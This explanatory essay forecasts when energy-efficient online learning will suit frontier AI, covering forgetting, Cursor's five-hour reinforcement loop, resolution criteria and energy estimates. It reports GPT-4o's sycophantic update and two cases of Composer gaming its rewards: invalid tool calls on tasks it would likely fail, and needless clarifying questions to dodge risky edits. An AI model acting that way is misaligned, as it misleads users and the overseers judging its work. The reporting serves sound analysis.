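# Forecasting when energy-efficient online learning will become practical for frontier AI

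## Why today's models are trained first and then fixed

Large language models, the systems behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, produce text by predicting it one small piece at a time. A model's weights are the numbers (hundreds of billions of them in the biggest models) that determine how it turns the text it receives into a prediction. A laboratory trains a model by repeatedly adjusting its weights to improve the predictions, then stops, tests the model and releases it. People then run the model with its weights unchanged, a phase called inference. *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues, 2024) describes deep learning, the family of methods behind these systems, as "almost always used in two phases" of this kind.

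The alternative is online learning, which changes the weights using the stream of data a model meets in use, soon after it meets it. Existing products can remember past chats without doing this. Claude may recall something a user mentioned last month, but *Teaching AI to learn*, from the AI news site Transformer, explains that software saved the chat in a separate database where the model can look it up. The weights stay the same. Forecasting when online learning will become practical for frontier models, the most capable of the day, starts with why developers keep training and use separate. Cost is one reason, and the difficulty of trusting a model that keeps changing is at least as important.

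### A model small enough to follow

In February 2026, Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, published *microgpt*, a 200-line Python program that shows how a language model works. It trains on about 32,000 first names and then invents new ones. Because the model works with numbers, a tokenizer first cuts the text into tokens and gives each a number. *microgpt* has 27 tokens, which are the 26 letters plus a marker for the start and end of a name. Commercial models have around 100,000, and a common word is usually a single token. The program has 4,192 weights, which start out random.

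The name "emma", with the marker at each end, makes six tokens and so five predictions: what follows the marker, what follows "e", and so on. For each prediction, the program looks up a list of 16 numbers that represents the token and another that represents its position, adds them, and multiplies the result by successive tables of weights. One stage, attention, mixes in information from earlier letters, and the next works on each position separately. The program ends up with 27 scores, which it converts into probabilities for the next token. This computation is the forward pass.

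Training needs a measure of how wrong each prediction was. The usual measure, called the loss, is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. With 27 possible tokens, an untrained model gives each about the same probability, so its loss is near ln 27, or 3.3. A perfect model would have a loss of zero.

Backpropagation then finds which way to nudge each weight. Karpathy illustrates this with the loss L = a × b + a, where a = 2 and b = 3, so L = 8. A tiny increase in a raises L by b + 1 = 4 times that increase, and a tiny increase in b raises L by a = 2 times that increase. These rates, 4 and 2, are the gradients. Backpropagation computes them for every weight in one sweep from the loss back to the input, multiplying the rates of change along each path. An optimizer then moves every weight a little way against its gradient. With a step size of 0.01,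 a becomes 1.96, b becomes 2.98, and the loss drops to about 7.80. *microgpt* uses a popular optimizer called Adam, which also keeps running averages of each weight's recent gradients and of their squares, and uses them to set the size of each step.

After 1,000 such steps, which take about a minute on a laptop, the loss has fallen from 3.3 to roughly 2.37. The program then stops changing the weights and runs only the forward pass, picking a letter, feeding it back in and repeating until it picks the end marker. It produces names like "kamon", "karai" and "vialan". Developers train commercial models with the same training loop, first on trillions of tokens of text, then on curated conversations, and then with reinforcement learning, in which the model generates answers, people or other programs score them, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely.

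### Why training and serving came apart

This arithmetic allows a model to learn as it works. *microgpt* comes close, since it updates its weights after every name. Its printed losses over the first five steps, 3.37, 3.42, 3.18, 3.07 and 3.22, suggest the drawback. Each step uses a different name, and the gradient from one name reflects that name's quirks as well as anything true of names in general. Large laboratories therefore average the gradient over a batch of examples before updating the weights. According to Karpathy, production models use batches of millions of tokens per step.

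Batches that big create a memory problem. In the sum above, the gradient of a × b with respect to a is b, so the computer has to keep b until it calculates the gradient. Likewise, a network's backward pass needs the intermediate results of the forward pass, called activations, for every layer and every token in the batch. Inference can discard nearly all of these immediately, keeping only a cache of attention values that later tokens will need. Training with Adam also stores each weight's gradient and two running averages, so it holds four numbers per weight where inference holds one. The numbers used in inference can also be smaller, because engineers commonly train in 16-bit numbers and then round the weights to eight or even four bits for serving. A four-bit number has only sixteen possible values, so most small updates to a weight in that format would be lost to rounding.

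A frontier training run is too large for one chip, so laboratories run it on thousands of accelerators (GPUs, TPUs and similar chips built for the matrix arithmetic of neural networks) for months. At every step, the chips must combine their gradients so that they all start the next step with the same weights. This requires very fast links between the chips, and one slow chip can delay all the others.

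When a model is serving users, somebody is waiting for the next word, so delay matters in a way it doesn't for one example in a training batch. Providers keep the price down by loading one copy of the weights onto a chip and using it to process many users' requests together. If each user had a private version of the whole model, that saving would disappear, because the chip would need to hold or swap in hundreds of billions of numbers per person. Adapters, which are small sets of extra weights trained on top of a fixed model, partly solve this problem. Transformer compares the memory one adapter takes to that of a short iPhone video, and notes that Google already lets business customers tune its Gemini models this way. Adapters work for modest changes but become unwieldy for large ones.

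Chip makers now design separate hardware for training and inference. In April 2026 Google announced two designs for its eighth-generation TPU, the TPU 8t for training and the TPU 8i for inference. Vahdat's *Our eighth generation TPUs* presents them as purpose-built architectures. *Inside Google's TPU V8 strategy*, from Tom's Hardware, reports that the training chip links up in groups of as many as 9,600, while the inference chip is built for low delay. A laboratory that wanted to learn from its users could still train on one fleet and send updated weights to the other. How "online" that learning was would depend on how long the round trip took and what had to be done to the weights before they were deployed.

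### Forgetting

After further training, developers have to check that the model has not become worse at something else. If the finished *microgpt* were trained further on city names alone, each step would lower the loss on cities, but the loss would not reward staying good at first names. Since the same 4,192 weights encode both, the new training would overwrite the old. McCloskey and Cohen described this effect, called catastrophic forgetting, in 1989. *A Brief Introduction to Continual Learning*, an explainer on how models can learn new skills without losing old ones, relates it to a trade-off researchers have known about since the 1980s. A network that takes in new material easily also loses old material easily, while one stable enough to keep the old material learns little.

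The standard remedy is replay, which mixes some of the old data in with the new. Most people who adapt a model can't do this properly because, as *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates* (2026) points out, its developer keeps some or all of the original training data private. The developer has that data and can use replay. The explainer describes a recipe that replays a small fraction of old data while raising and then lowering the step size, which matched full retraining in tests on models of up to 10 billion weights. So Transformer overstates the problem when it writes that developers must retrain a model on everything it has already learned to update it. They can add to a model in large, carefully mixed instalments, though a live stream of user data is much less orderly.

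*Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues, 2025) compares almost 30 pairs of models, each pair being one model before and after a further round of training. For each pair, the study counted the individual questions in 12 public benchmarks whose answers went from right to wrong, then subtracted the number expected by chance. Without this correction, a model that guesses at random both times on two-option questions would seem to forget a quarter of them. Forgetting was low to moderate, well below what the older literature suggested, and was worst on questions about culture and general knowledge. Larger models mostly forgot less, whereas an earlier study by Luo and colleagues, which trained models on a series of tasks, found that forgetting grew with model size.

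The disagreement probably comes from differences in how the models were trained. Harmon and colleagues tested the pipelines that developers actually use, with large and varied datasets, so their results are the better guide to ordinary model releases. Online learning looks more like the sequential set-ups that gave the more pessimistic results, since data from use arrives in whatever order users supply it. Studies may also underestimate the losses. *CapTrack* (2026), a proposal for testing forgetting more broadly, notes that most earlier studies checked only a small fraction of the abilities that matter in real use. However, some of what looks like forgetting is a failure to retrieve knowledge the model still has. Harmon and colleagues describe models specialised for programming that answer a question about a US president and then continue with code, sometimes with the answer inside the code.

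Several methods for limiting forgetting reduce the influence of high-loss passages, the ones a model predicts worst, because training on them has been observed to cause most of the forgetting. But *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting* argues that on some tasks the high-loss tokens are exactly what the model needs to learn, and proposes taking smaller steps on them instead of leaving them out. Networks can also lose the ability to learn anything new. Dohare and colleagues found that this happened gradually to networks trained with standard methods on long sequences of image-recognition and reinforcement-learning problems, until they did no better than a shallow network.

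### The risk of an untested change

Developers know to look for forgetting, but the best-documented case of a change going wrong in a deployed model involved sycophancy, a fault that the developer had no test for. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that went out to users on 24 and 25 April 2025. Among other changes, the update added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened the signal that had kept flattery in check. The new version validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions.

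The update had been through a full review. Offline tests looked good, and the small share of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers had said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI launched it anyway because the numbers were favourable. No test in the release process measured sycophancy. By Sunday the 27th the company could see the problem, and on Monday it began a rollback to the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

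That was a single batch update, reviewed by people, with a known good checkpoint (a saved copy of the weights) to return to. A model that updated every day would have had two or three more updates on top of the faulty one by Monday, some of them possibly trained on users' approving reactions to the flattery. People could also deliberately make such a model racist, to take Transformer's example, by feeding it the right conversations. Continued learning also makes test results harder to interpret. With fixed weights, the model people use is the one that was tested. According to Transformer, the computer scientist Yejin Choi warned at Davos in early 2026 that once a model goes on learning after release, its earlier safety tests "may not be valid anymore".

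### The brain's twenty watts

Animals learn while they perceive, think and move, with no separate training phase. *How does the brain do more with less energy?* (Wang, 2026) reports that the human brain supports perception, memory, learning, thought and movement on about 20 watts. That is roughly half a kilowatt-hour a day. *Brain-inspired energy efficient technologies for next-generation artificial intelligence* (Chiel, Coggan and colleagues, 2026) compares this with the world's largest supercomputer, which draws more than a million times as much power. The comparison somewhat overstates the brain's advantage, because a brain serves one body while a large computing installation may serve millions of people. A brain also starts with structure that evolution shaped over a very long time.

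For online learning, the energy used by learning itself is more relevant. *Postsynaptic Potential Energy as Determinant of Synaptic Plasticity* (2022) cites estimates from rat brains that changing the strength of synapses, the connections between neurons, uses 4.0 to 11.2 per cent as much energy as fast excitatory signalling across them. All synaptic signalling together uses about 44 per cent of neurons' energy, so changing the connections would use under 5 per cent. New learning in the brain also doesn't erase old learning the way it does in an artificial network. Transformer gives the usual explanation, that the hippocampus stores new memories quickly in patterns that overlap little, while the neocortex adjusts its connections slowly.

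So a physical system can learn while it acts, on very little power, and the learning itself uses only a small part of that power. This shows that efficient online learning is possible, but it is much weaker evidence about when engineers will achieve it. Wang writes that it "remains unclear why the brain works so efficiently", and engineers can't copy a principle that nobody has identified. Imitating the brain's details in software instead looks hopeless, because Chiel and colleagues cite an estimate that mimicking a human brain on present computers would take orders of magnitude more energy than the United States produces in a year. The differences they list between brains and today's networks include neurons that stay mostly silent and connections that are sparse and three-dimensional, but it isn't obvious which differences matter.

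Developers could get some or all of the way to energy-efficient online learning by four routes. Ordinary accelerators may become cheap enough to run that standard training can continue while a model is in use. Learning rules that don't use backpropagation would remove the backward pass and much of the storage it needs. Neuromorphic chips are modeled more directly on the brain. They keep memory next to computation and work only when events called spikes arrive. Analog hardware does the matrix arithmetic with voltages and currents inside the devices that store the weights, and could in principle update those weights in place.

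## Stating the question so that it can be settled

A forecaster has to define the target before estimating when any of these four routes will reach it. The phrase "always-learning AI" covers at least three arrangements, and people already use some of them. Experts' dates for continual learning probably differ partly because they have different arrangements in mind.

### Notes, shared weights and private weights

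With external memory, the weights stay fixed and the model reads notes about its past work. *Prosaic Continual Learning*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that this is enough for most practical purposes. After finishing a task, the model writes a few short memories, such as a company's preference for communicating in German, and reads them at the start of every later task. It also saves longer documentation to disk and reads it only when a later task needs it.

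The notes a model saves as memories share the context window, the amount of text it can take in at once, with the work itself. In the essay author's made-up example, the window holds a million tokens and a large task needs 500,000 of them. Ten tasks a day, each adding 1,000 tokens of notes, would fill the other half in 50 days. By then the developer may have released a better model, which inherits the notes and compresses them. The weak point is the quality of the notes. The author thinks current models aren't very good at judging what a fresh copy of themselves would need to know, and finds that Kimi K2.5 brings up old notes where they don't belong. Developers could train models to write better notes, but that training would happen in the laboratory, and the deployed model's weights would still be fixed.

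A shared update changes a model's weights using data from many users, then serves the new weights to all of them. Leading laboratories have already done this. OpenAI's faulty GPT-4o update drew on users' ratings, and xAI improved Grok 4.5 with coding data from the programming tool Cursor, according to Free Press Journal's *Grok 4.5 Enters Private Beta At SpaceX & Tesla*. These updates arrive at the pace of ordinary releases, so the remaining uncertainty is how frequent they will become.

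An individual update changes weights that belong to one user, organisation or agent. This is closest to what people picture when they imagine an AI colleague who learns the job. The tuning that Google sells to business customers produces private weights, but the customer has to assemble examples and start a training job, and the model then stays the same until somebody runs another. *Prosaic Continual Learning* also raises the question of what happens to private weights when a new model comes out. An adapter fits the model it was trained on, so the owner would have to train it again for the new one.

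These categories can be hard to tell apart. The same essay imagines a system that keeps the day's lessons as notes, trains the relevant ones into a copy of the model every hour, and swaps the copy in. A user might never notice the difference between this system and a model with a very good memory. Someone with full access could tell by deleting the notes and starting a new conversation. If the changed behaviour persists, it is stored in the weights. If it also appears in other users' conversations, the update is shared.

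### Cursor's five-hour loop

The clearest existing case of frequent shared updates comes from Cursor, which makes a code editor with a built-in AI agent. In March 2026, according to Daily Dose of Data Science, the company described a method it calls real-time RL (reinforcement learning). Cursor had first used the method on Tab, its autocomplete model, and then on Composer, its model for larger programming tasks.

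Developers usually train coding models in simulated environments, where a program scores the model's work on realistic tasks. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, explain that the computer is fairly easy to simulate, but the person overseeing the model is much harder. Federico Cassano, a researcher at Cursor, says in Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks* that a model can sometimes detect that it is in a fake environment. Training on real use avoids both problems.

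Each cycle begins with a deployed checkpoint. Software in the editor records how users respond to it, which gives Cursor billions of tokens of interactions. Cursor turns the responses into rewards, based for example on whether the user kept a suggested edit or sent a dissatisfied follow-up message. It then updates all of the model's weights and runs regression tests, including its own benchmark, CursorBench, to check that the new version isn't worse than the old one. If the results are good, the new checkpoint goes live. The cycle takes about five hours, so Cursor can ship several versions in a day.

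A short cycle also helps training because the model being trained is the same, or nearly the same, as the one that produced the data. Rewards earned by an older version may reflect mistakes the current one no longer makes, and Jackson and colleagues warn that training on such data increases the chance of pushing a behaviour past the point where it helps.

Cursor measured the effect on Composer 1.5 with A/B tests, which give different users different versions and compare the results. The tests ran behind Auto, the setting in which Cursor picks the model for the user. Edits that persisted in the codebase rose by 2.28 per cent, dissatisfied follow-ups fell by 3.13 per cent, and latency, the wait for a response, fell by 10.3 per cent. These gains are modest and a little hard to interpret, because Jackson and colleagues don't report baseline rates, sample sizes, margins of error or the number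 of cycles the gains took. Two of the three measures are also close to the rewards used in training. Training a model to make edits that people keep should increase the number of such edits, whether or not the software gets better.

The loop twice led Composer to game its rewards. In one case, the problem involved tool calls, which Composer uses to read files and run commands. Cursor at first discarded any example with an invalid tool call, so these calls never earned a bad score. Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, until Cursor started counting them as negative examples.

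In the other, subtler episode, part of the reward depended on the edits Composer made, and the model couldn't be penalized for code it didn't write. Composer learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions. Some questions are useful, but the reward did nothing to discourage unnecessary ones, and the rate of editing fell steeply. Cursor's staff noticed this through monitoring and changed the reward. A fault like this can raise the share of edits that persist while making the product less useful, because safe edits are more likely to survive.

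Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating is harder to get away with in real use, because a benchmark records a higher score while a person who needs working code will object. That seems right for programming, where users tend to notice bad work. It's less reassuring elsewhere, since users' ratings helped produce GPT-4o's flattery.

Composer still doesn't learn from each interaction. Suppose a programmer's session runs to 100,000 tokens and the batch to two billion. The session is then one part in 20,000 of the data behind the next checkpoint, and Jackson and colleagues write that even fresh data is noisy enough to need large batches before progress shows. The training loop also extracts very little from each session. If the programmer explains that their company never uses a certain library, the reward reflects at most their dissatisfaction. Ten minutes later the model will have the same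 weights and make the same mistake, unless a note in the context prevents it. Five hours later it will have new weights but will probably still make the mistake. If a checkpoint did learn the rule, it would apply it to every other company as well.

### What the leading laboratories have announced

A web search in early December 2026 found no announcement from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or any other leading laboratory that it updates its main model's weights daily from deployment data. This does not prove that none of them does, since laboratories may not disclose their training schedules.

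The closest claim concerns Grok 4.20, which xAI put into public beta in February 2026. AIGazine describes a weekly cycle in which xAI deploys the model, gathers user feedback, improves the model and checks the result with A/B tests. BASENOR's *Grok 4.20 Is Live* (2026), a post on a vendor's blog, reports that Musk confirmed the weekly upgrades on 18 March. Neither source is strong, and a company can upgrade a product by changing its instructions or tools without changing the model's weights. Even if the reports are accurate, weekly updates are seven times less frequent than daily ones. By November, EconoTimes' *Musk Says Grok 4.8 Enters Reinforcement Learning Before Limited Rollout* (2026) was describing the familiar sequence of pretraining, reinforcement learning and then release for the next model.

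Companies also describe model updates in looser language. According to CBS News, xAI said after Grok 3 posted antisemitic remarks in 2025 that X's millions of users helped it to "quickly identify and update the model" where training could be improved. Someone who wants the question to resolve yes could call that online learning, though the statement gives no schedule or method for the updates.

### Frontier, energy-efficient, practical

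Suppose a forecaster predicts "practical, energy-efficient online learning for frontier AI by 2029". Each of the three adjectives is vague enough that the forecaster could claim success too early.

The prediction has more or less come true already if "frontier" is left out. Feuerriegel (2026), in *Predictive maintenance in manufacturing*, tested continual learning on five years of maintenance data from Bosch, covering 25 product configurations. The machines generate too much data for the company to keep it all and retrain repeatedly, so the models had to learn new configurations without losing the old ones. Continual learning beat the alternatives, which included simple fine-tuning and a separate model for each configuration, and cut cost-related measures by more than 40 per cent. Factories can also buy the technique, for example as a feature of MVTec's machine-vision software, listed in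 Automation World's *Deep Learning Software Upgrade* (2026). But predicting machine maintenance is a narrow job, and success at it is poor evidence that the technique would work for a model with hundreds of billions of weights that has to stay good at a wide range of tasks.

Benchmarks can stretch the meaning of "frontier" in a less obvious way. On a coding index from the firm Artificial Analysis, Composer 2.5 beat Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 at their lower reasoning settings, according to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*. It cost $0.44 per task in its fast mode, against $4.14 for Opus 4.7 at its maximum setting. That puts it close to the frontier in programming, but a coding index doesn't test most of what a frontier model does. Cursor also built Composer 2.5 on Kimi K2.5, a model whose weights the Chinese company Moonshot had released openly.

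Ownership can also stretch the word "frontier". Cursor was an independent start-up when it described its loop, and the model in that loop was Composer. In June 2026 SpaceX, which also owns xAI, announced that it was buying Cursor, and The National (2026) quotes its hope that the Cursor team would help to advance "our frontier AI capabilities". The $60 billion deal closed on 14 August, according to The Next Web's *SpaceX has closed its $60bn Cursor deal*, and on 30 November Cursor became Grok Build, as Bonifacic (2026) reported in *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified*. Somebody could now defend each word of the claim that a frontier laboratory's Grok product learns from its users every five hours, even though the main Grok models come out as separate releases. These include Grok 4.5 in July, which the company trained alongside Cursor, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026).

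"Energy-efficient" is even looser, because it has no definite meaning without a comparison. Almost any update looks efficient next to retraining the whole model, and a new chip looks efficient next to an old one. The result also depends on what is counted. Suppose that learning from a token takes three times as much energy as running inference on it, and that the system does both. A system that learns from every token then uses four times the energy of inference alone. If it learns from one token in ten, the total is only 1.3 times, and a company could truthfully advertise either figure. Cursor published no energy figures. Its 10.3 per cent fall in latency may mean that Composer used less energy per answer, but it does not account for the energy used in the training loop.

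"Practical" can be defined too weakly, so that a demonstration, a trial for a few customers, or a service that only customers like banks can afford would count. It can also be defined too broadly. If online learning is practical once a product gets better at somebody's job the more they use it, then a model with fixed weights and good notes would qualify, as *Prosaic Continual Learning* argues. A forecaster may well think that this outcome matters more than weight updates do, but it is a different prediction.

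### Three questions with resolution criteria

Three narrower questions avoid most of these problems:

1. The shared-update question: when will a leading laboratory update its flagship model's weights from deployment data at least daily?
2. The individual-update question: when will a leading laboratory offer individual updates as a standard product, at no more than twice the energy of inference alone?
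3. The new-hardware question: when will a near-frontier model learn on neuromorphic or analog chips with at least ten times less measured energy than the best ordinary accelerators of that date?

Forecasters need some shared definitions. A leading laboratory can be one of the five developers whose best public models rank highest, on the day of the claimed success, on a broad index chosen in advance. Its flagship is its most capable general-purpose model available to the public. The exact number of developers matters less than fixing it before the evidence comes in.

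For the shared-update question, the evidence should show new weights going live on at least 25 of 30 consecutive days, which leaves room for a few versions to fail their tests. Each new version should include learning from data less than a week old. Otherwise a laboratory could meet the criterion by training on last year's conversations and releasing the result in daily portions. Technical documentation from the laboratory, an audit or a regulator's finding would settle the question, but an executive's post on social media shouldn't. Outsiders can't easily check, because a model's answers to a fixed set of prompts also change when the company rewrites the model's instructions or sends requests to a different model. A laboratory might therefore meet the criterion months before anyone can show it, so a forecaster should state whether the date is for the event or for its disclosure.

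Cursor comes close to qualifying. Its updates use fresh deployment data and change all the weights, and a five-hour cycle is much faster than daily, although "as often as every five hours" describes its fastest pace and doesn't show that it kept up daily updates for 30 days. It doesn't qualify because Composer was not the flagship model of a leading laboratory. The SpaceX purchase doesn't change that, even if xAI ranks in the top five, because xAI's flagship is Grok. Laboratories will probably try daily updates on a smaller or more specialised model first, as Cursor did, so a case like this is a reason to expect a yes sooner, though it doesn't count as a yes itself.

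The individual-update question should require that a customer can buy the service at a published price, without a special contract, and that the customer's model then changes through use, without the customer preparing a dataset. The energy test should compare a month of the same requests with learning switched on and switched off. It should count everything that learning adds, including storing and loading private weights and running safety and regression tests, which could be the largest item. Cursor can spread the energy used to test a checkpoint over all its users. But if a private model goes through a million tokens of tests every day to serve someone who uses 100,000, the tests process ten times as many tokens as the user does, which puts the service far over the limit even before counting the energy used for learning.

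The question must also require proof that the model learned something, because a provider could meet any energy limit with updates too small to matter. With the notes deleted, the updated model should do better than the original on new tasks from the same customer. Prices are a poor substitute for energy measurements, since companies often sell AI services below cost. Cursor does not meet the question's conditions, because it served one set of weights to everyone and published no energy data. Jackson and colleagues write that they are exploring ways to tailor Composer to particular organisations. If each organisation got its own weights, those would count as individual updates, though still not to a leading laboratory's flagship model.

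For the new-hardware question, a near-frontier model can be one that matches the best public model of a year earlier on the chosen index. Its weights have to change on the neuromorphic or analog chip itself. The energy figure has to come from a meter on the whole system, including memory and any conventional processors, and the ordinary accelerators in the comparison must reach the same accuracy on the same task. Simulated chips and results extrapolated from small networks don't count. The Cursor case has no bearing on this question because the company described a data pipeline and a training method, with no new kind of chip. Daily shared updates and affordable individual ones could both arrive on ordinary accelerators while the new-hardware question stays open for decades, so a forecast for it should include a probability that the answer is never.

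## Calculating what a weight update costs on today's hardware

Under the individual-update question, a provider can use at most twice the energy of inference alone. Whether it could stay within that limit depends on how much more energy it takes to learn from a token than to read one. The usual estimate of three times as much comes from counting arithmetic operations and holds up fairly well, but several other multipliers matter more.

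### Counting the arithmetic

Most of the computation in a language model is multiplying lists of numbers by tables of weights. In the forward pass, the chip multiplies each weight by one input number and adds the product to the total for one output. A table of four weights that turns two inputs into two outputs therefore takes eight operations, and a model with N weights takes about 2N operations per token.

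In the backward pass, the chip uses the same table of four weights and two error numbers, which measure how much the loss would change if each output changed. It calculates how much the loss would change with each input, which is needed for the layer below, and this takes eight operations. It also calculates the gradient of each weight by multiplying the weight's input by its output's error and adding the result to a running sum for the batch, which takes another eight. The backward pass therefore takes about 4N operations per token for N weights, so training on a token takes 6N, compared with 2N for reading it. *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know*, a chapter of the online textbook *How To Scale Your Model*, derives the same rule for a whole language model.

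N counts only the weights that a token uses. Many large models are mixtures of experts, which send each token through a small part of the network. Thinking Machines' *Models & Pricing*, the price list of a service that trains adapters on other developers' models, lists Kimi-K2.6 as having a trillion weights, of which each token uses 32 billion. Reading a token therefore takes about 64 billion operations, and training on it takes about 192 billion.

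Training an adapter takes less arithmetic than full training. In LoRA, the most common kind of adapter, the original table W stays frozen and the model uses W + BA instead, where B and A are two thin tables. If W is 1,000 by 1,000, it holds a million weights. If B and A are each 1,000 long and 5 wide (a width known as the rank), together they hold 10,000, a hundredth as many. The chip still runs the forward pass and sends the error signal back through W, but it can skip computing gradients for W's million weights. *LoRA Without Regret* (Thinking Machines, 2025) calculates that this takes slightly more than two-thirds of the operations of full training. Learning through an adapter therefore takes about twice as many operations as reading.

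Two practical matters can increase the computation that training needs. Training has to keep the activations from the forward pass, and the textbook's example, a batch of 4 million tokens in a 64-layer model, would produce about 84 terabytes of them. Engineers usually store some and recompute the rest. Recomputing all of them would add a second forward pass and bring the total to four times the computation of reading. The 2N rule also leaves out the part of attention that compares every token with every earlier one. That part grows with the square of the text's length, and for a model that represents each token with 8,000 numbers, it matches all the other arithmetic at about 64,000 tokens. It adds to both reading and training, so the ratio between them stays near three, but learning from one very long session takes more computation than learning from the same text cut into pieces.

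### Why generating costs so much more than reading

Arithmetic uses only part of a chip's energy. A joule is the energy a one-watt device uses in a second, and a picojoule is a trillionth of a joule. *TokenJoule* (Karfakis, Yao and colleagues, 2026), a method for predicting the energy use of AI chips, lists 0.70 picojoules for one matrix operation on Nvidia's A100 chip and about 105 picojoules for fetching one byte from the chip's main memory. A weight is usually two bytes, so fetching it uses about 210 picojoules. That is about 150 times the 1.4 picojoules needed for the two operations the weight is used in.

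Energy per token depends on how many tokens share each weight fetch. When a model reads a prompt, all the tokens are available at once, so the chip can use each fetched weight on thousands of them. When a model generates text, each token depends on the one before, so the chip has to go through all the weights again for every new token. During generation, the chip can share a fetch only by generating text for many users at once. Batch size here means the number of texts the chip is working on together.

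Fetching the 16 gigabytes of weights in an 8-billion-weight model takes about 1.7 joules at the A100's rate, while the arithmetic for one token takes about 0.01 joules. A chip generating text for one person uses the full 1.7 joules for every token, plus the energy it uses while waiting for memory. With 64 people in the batch, each token's share of the fetch drops to 0.03 joules.

The measurements in the table follow this pattern. The Llama-3.1-8B figures come from *Characterization of Request and Token Energy Costs for LLM Inference Workloads* (Vellaisamy, Lam et al., 2026), the H100 figures from *Inference for Reasoning Models* (Verma, 2026), and the last row from *Where Do the Joules Go?* (Chung, Wu et al., 2026), a study of 46 models. All of these figures count only the chip's energy. Chung and colleagues report that accelerators account for 50 to 70 per cent of a data centre's energy,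 so the total energy use is perhaps 1.5 to 2 times the chip's.

| Model and chip | Task | Batch size | Joules per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, H200 | Reading 2,048-token prompts | 16 | 0.03 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, H200 | Generating | 16 | 1.3 |
| Qwen3-8B, H100 | Generating | 1 | 4.70 |
| Qwen3-8B, H100 | Generating | 16 | 0.32 |
| Qwen3-8B, H100 | Generating | 64 | 0.10 |
| Qwen3-32B, H100 | Generating | 1 | 12.85 |
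| Qwen3-32B, H100 | Generating | 64 | 0.30 |
| Qwen3-32B, B200 | Generating | 512 | 0.15 |

In the first pair of rows, generating a token takes about 40 times as much energy as reading one. Vellaisamy and colleagues ran research software that is slower than what providers use, which probably explains why their figure for generating is four times Verma's at the same batch size. With Verma's batch of 64, the ratio of generating to reading is only about three. The ratio for a busy provider is probably closer to three than to 40.

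*The Token-Energy Law of LLM Decode* (Niu, Sencer and colleagues, 2026) turns the pattern into a formula. The energy per generated token is the sum of a constant, a term for the bytes of weights divided by the batch size, a term for the bytes of each user's conversation history, and a term for the time the token takes. Adding users to the batch shrinks the weights term but not the history term, because each user has a separate conversation. With coefficients fitted to each combination of model and chip, the formula predicted average energy in new tests to within 3.73 per cent.

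### How much energy training uses

None of these studies gives joules per token for training. Karfakis and colleagues measured training runs, and their method predicted the energy of single-chip runs with an average error of 4.4 per cent, but they report the results as ratios of predicted to measured energy. An estimate has to start from the energy used for reading, which training resembles because both process whole passages in parallel. Tripling the 0.03 joules per token for reading gives about 0.1 joules per token for training an 8-billion-weight model. The true figure could easily be twice that, since training also moves activations and gradients in and out of memory.

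Even so, learning from a token appears to use about as much energy as generating one in a batch of 64, and less than generating one in a batch of 16. Prices are broadly consistent with this. Thinking Machines charges $1.87 to read a million tokens with its own Inkling model, $4.68 to generate them and $5.61 to train an adapter on them. For Kimi-K2.6, training is slightly cheaper than generating. Training is priced at 3.0 times reading for Inkling, 2.2 times for Kimi-K2.6 and 5.3 times for Kimi-K3.1-Pro, compared with a calculated energy ratio of about 2. Prices are only a loose check because they include profit margins and the cost of chips, but they make it unlikely that training on a token takes 20 or 50 times as much energy as reading it.

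The 6N count does not include changing the weights. For full training, *LoRAFusion* (2025), a paper on training adapters efficiently, counts 16 bytes of stored state per weight, which covers the weight itself, its gradient and the optimizer's running averages. Reading that state and writing the new values back moves about 28 bytes per weight. At the A100's rate, this takes about 2,900 picojoules, roughly 700 times the energy that the training arithmetic uses per weight for one token. A model that updated all its weights after every token would use almost all its energy to move this state. Updating once every 100,000 tokens would add less than 1 per cent to the energy used for arithmetic.

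Mixture-of-experts models need longer intervals between updates because the optimizer must process all the weights, not just the active ones. For a model with a trillion weights and 32 billion active, one full update uses as much energy as the training arithmetic for about 22,000 tokens. Epoch AI found a milder version of this effect by counting only operations. With very small batches, the backward pass takes three times as many operations as the forward pass, instead of twice as many, because few examples share the update. On these chips, learning from an event within the hour can therefore take little extra energy, but learning at every word would be extremely wasteful.

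Energy estimates based on operation counts can be inaccurate. Chung and colleagues compared a mixture-of-experts model that has 30 billion weights, 3 billion of them active, with an ordinary model that has 32 billion. Based on operation counts, the ordinary model should use about ten times as much energy per token, but they measured 3.56 times as much. Another mixture-of-experts model, with 22 billion of its 235 billion weights active, used more energy than the ordinary model because it needed several chips. Time on the chip is no better a guide. Karfakis and colleagues found that runs of nearly equal length differed up to 6.6-fold in energy.

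Some published formulas also use the wrong operation count. *From Tokens to Watt-hours* (Vartziotis, Kosteli and colleagues, 2026) estimates inference energy with six operations per weight, which is the figure for training. *LLM Inference Should Be Evaluated as Energy-to-Token Production* (2026) uses the correct figure of two. Anyone who compared the first paper's inference formula with the standard 6N for training would conclude that learning from a token takes no more energy than reading it. The first paper's simplified formula also assigns an input token 1.2 to 4 times as much energy as an output token, whereas measurements show that output tokens use more.

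### Passes, replay and repeated attempts

The three-to-one ratio applies to one pass over one token. A developer who wants a model to absorb a document usually trains on it several times, and ten passes take ten times as much compute as one. Replay adds to this because the model also trains on old data. One old token for every four new ones increases the compute by a quarter, and equal numbers of old and new tokens double it.

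Reinforcement learning can use far more energy than training on existing text, because the model has to generate the text it learns from. In one experiment in *LoRA Without Regret*, the model made 32 attempts at each mathematics problem. Suppose each attempt is 7,000 tokens long, about the average that Chung and colleagues measured for Qwen3-32B on reasoning problems, and generating a token uses three times as much energy as reading one. Generating and training on 32 attempts would then use as much energy as reading about 1.3 million tokens. Training once on a single written solution of the same length would use as much as reading 21,000 tokens, or 1/64 of that amount.

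The model also learns less from these attempts than their length suggests. Thinking Machines argues that this kind of reinforcement learning extracts about one bit of information from each attempt, because the only feedback is a score at the end. Ordinary training on text can extract up to about one bit per token.

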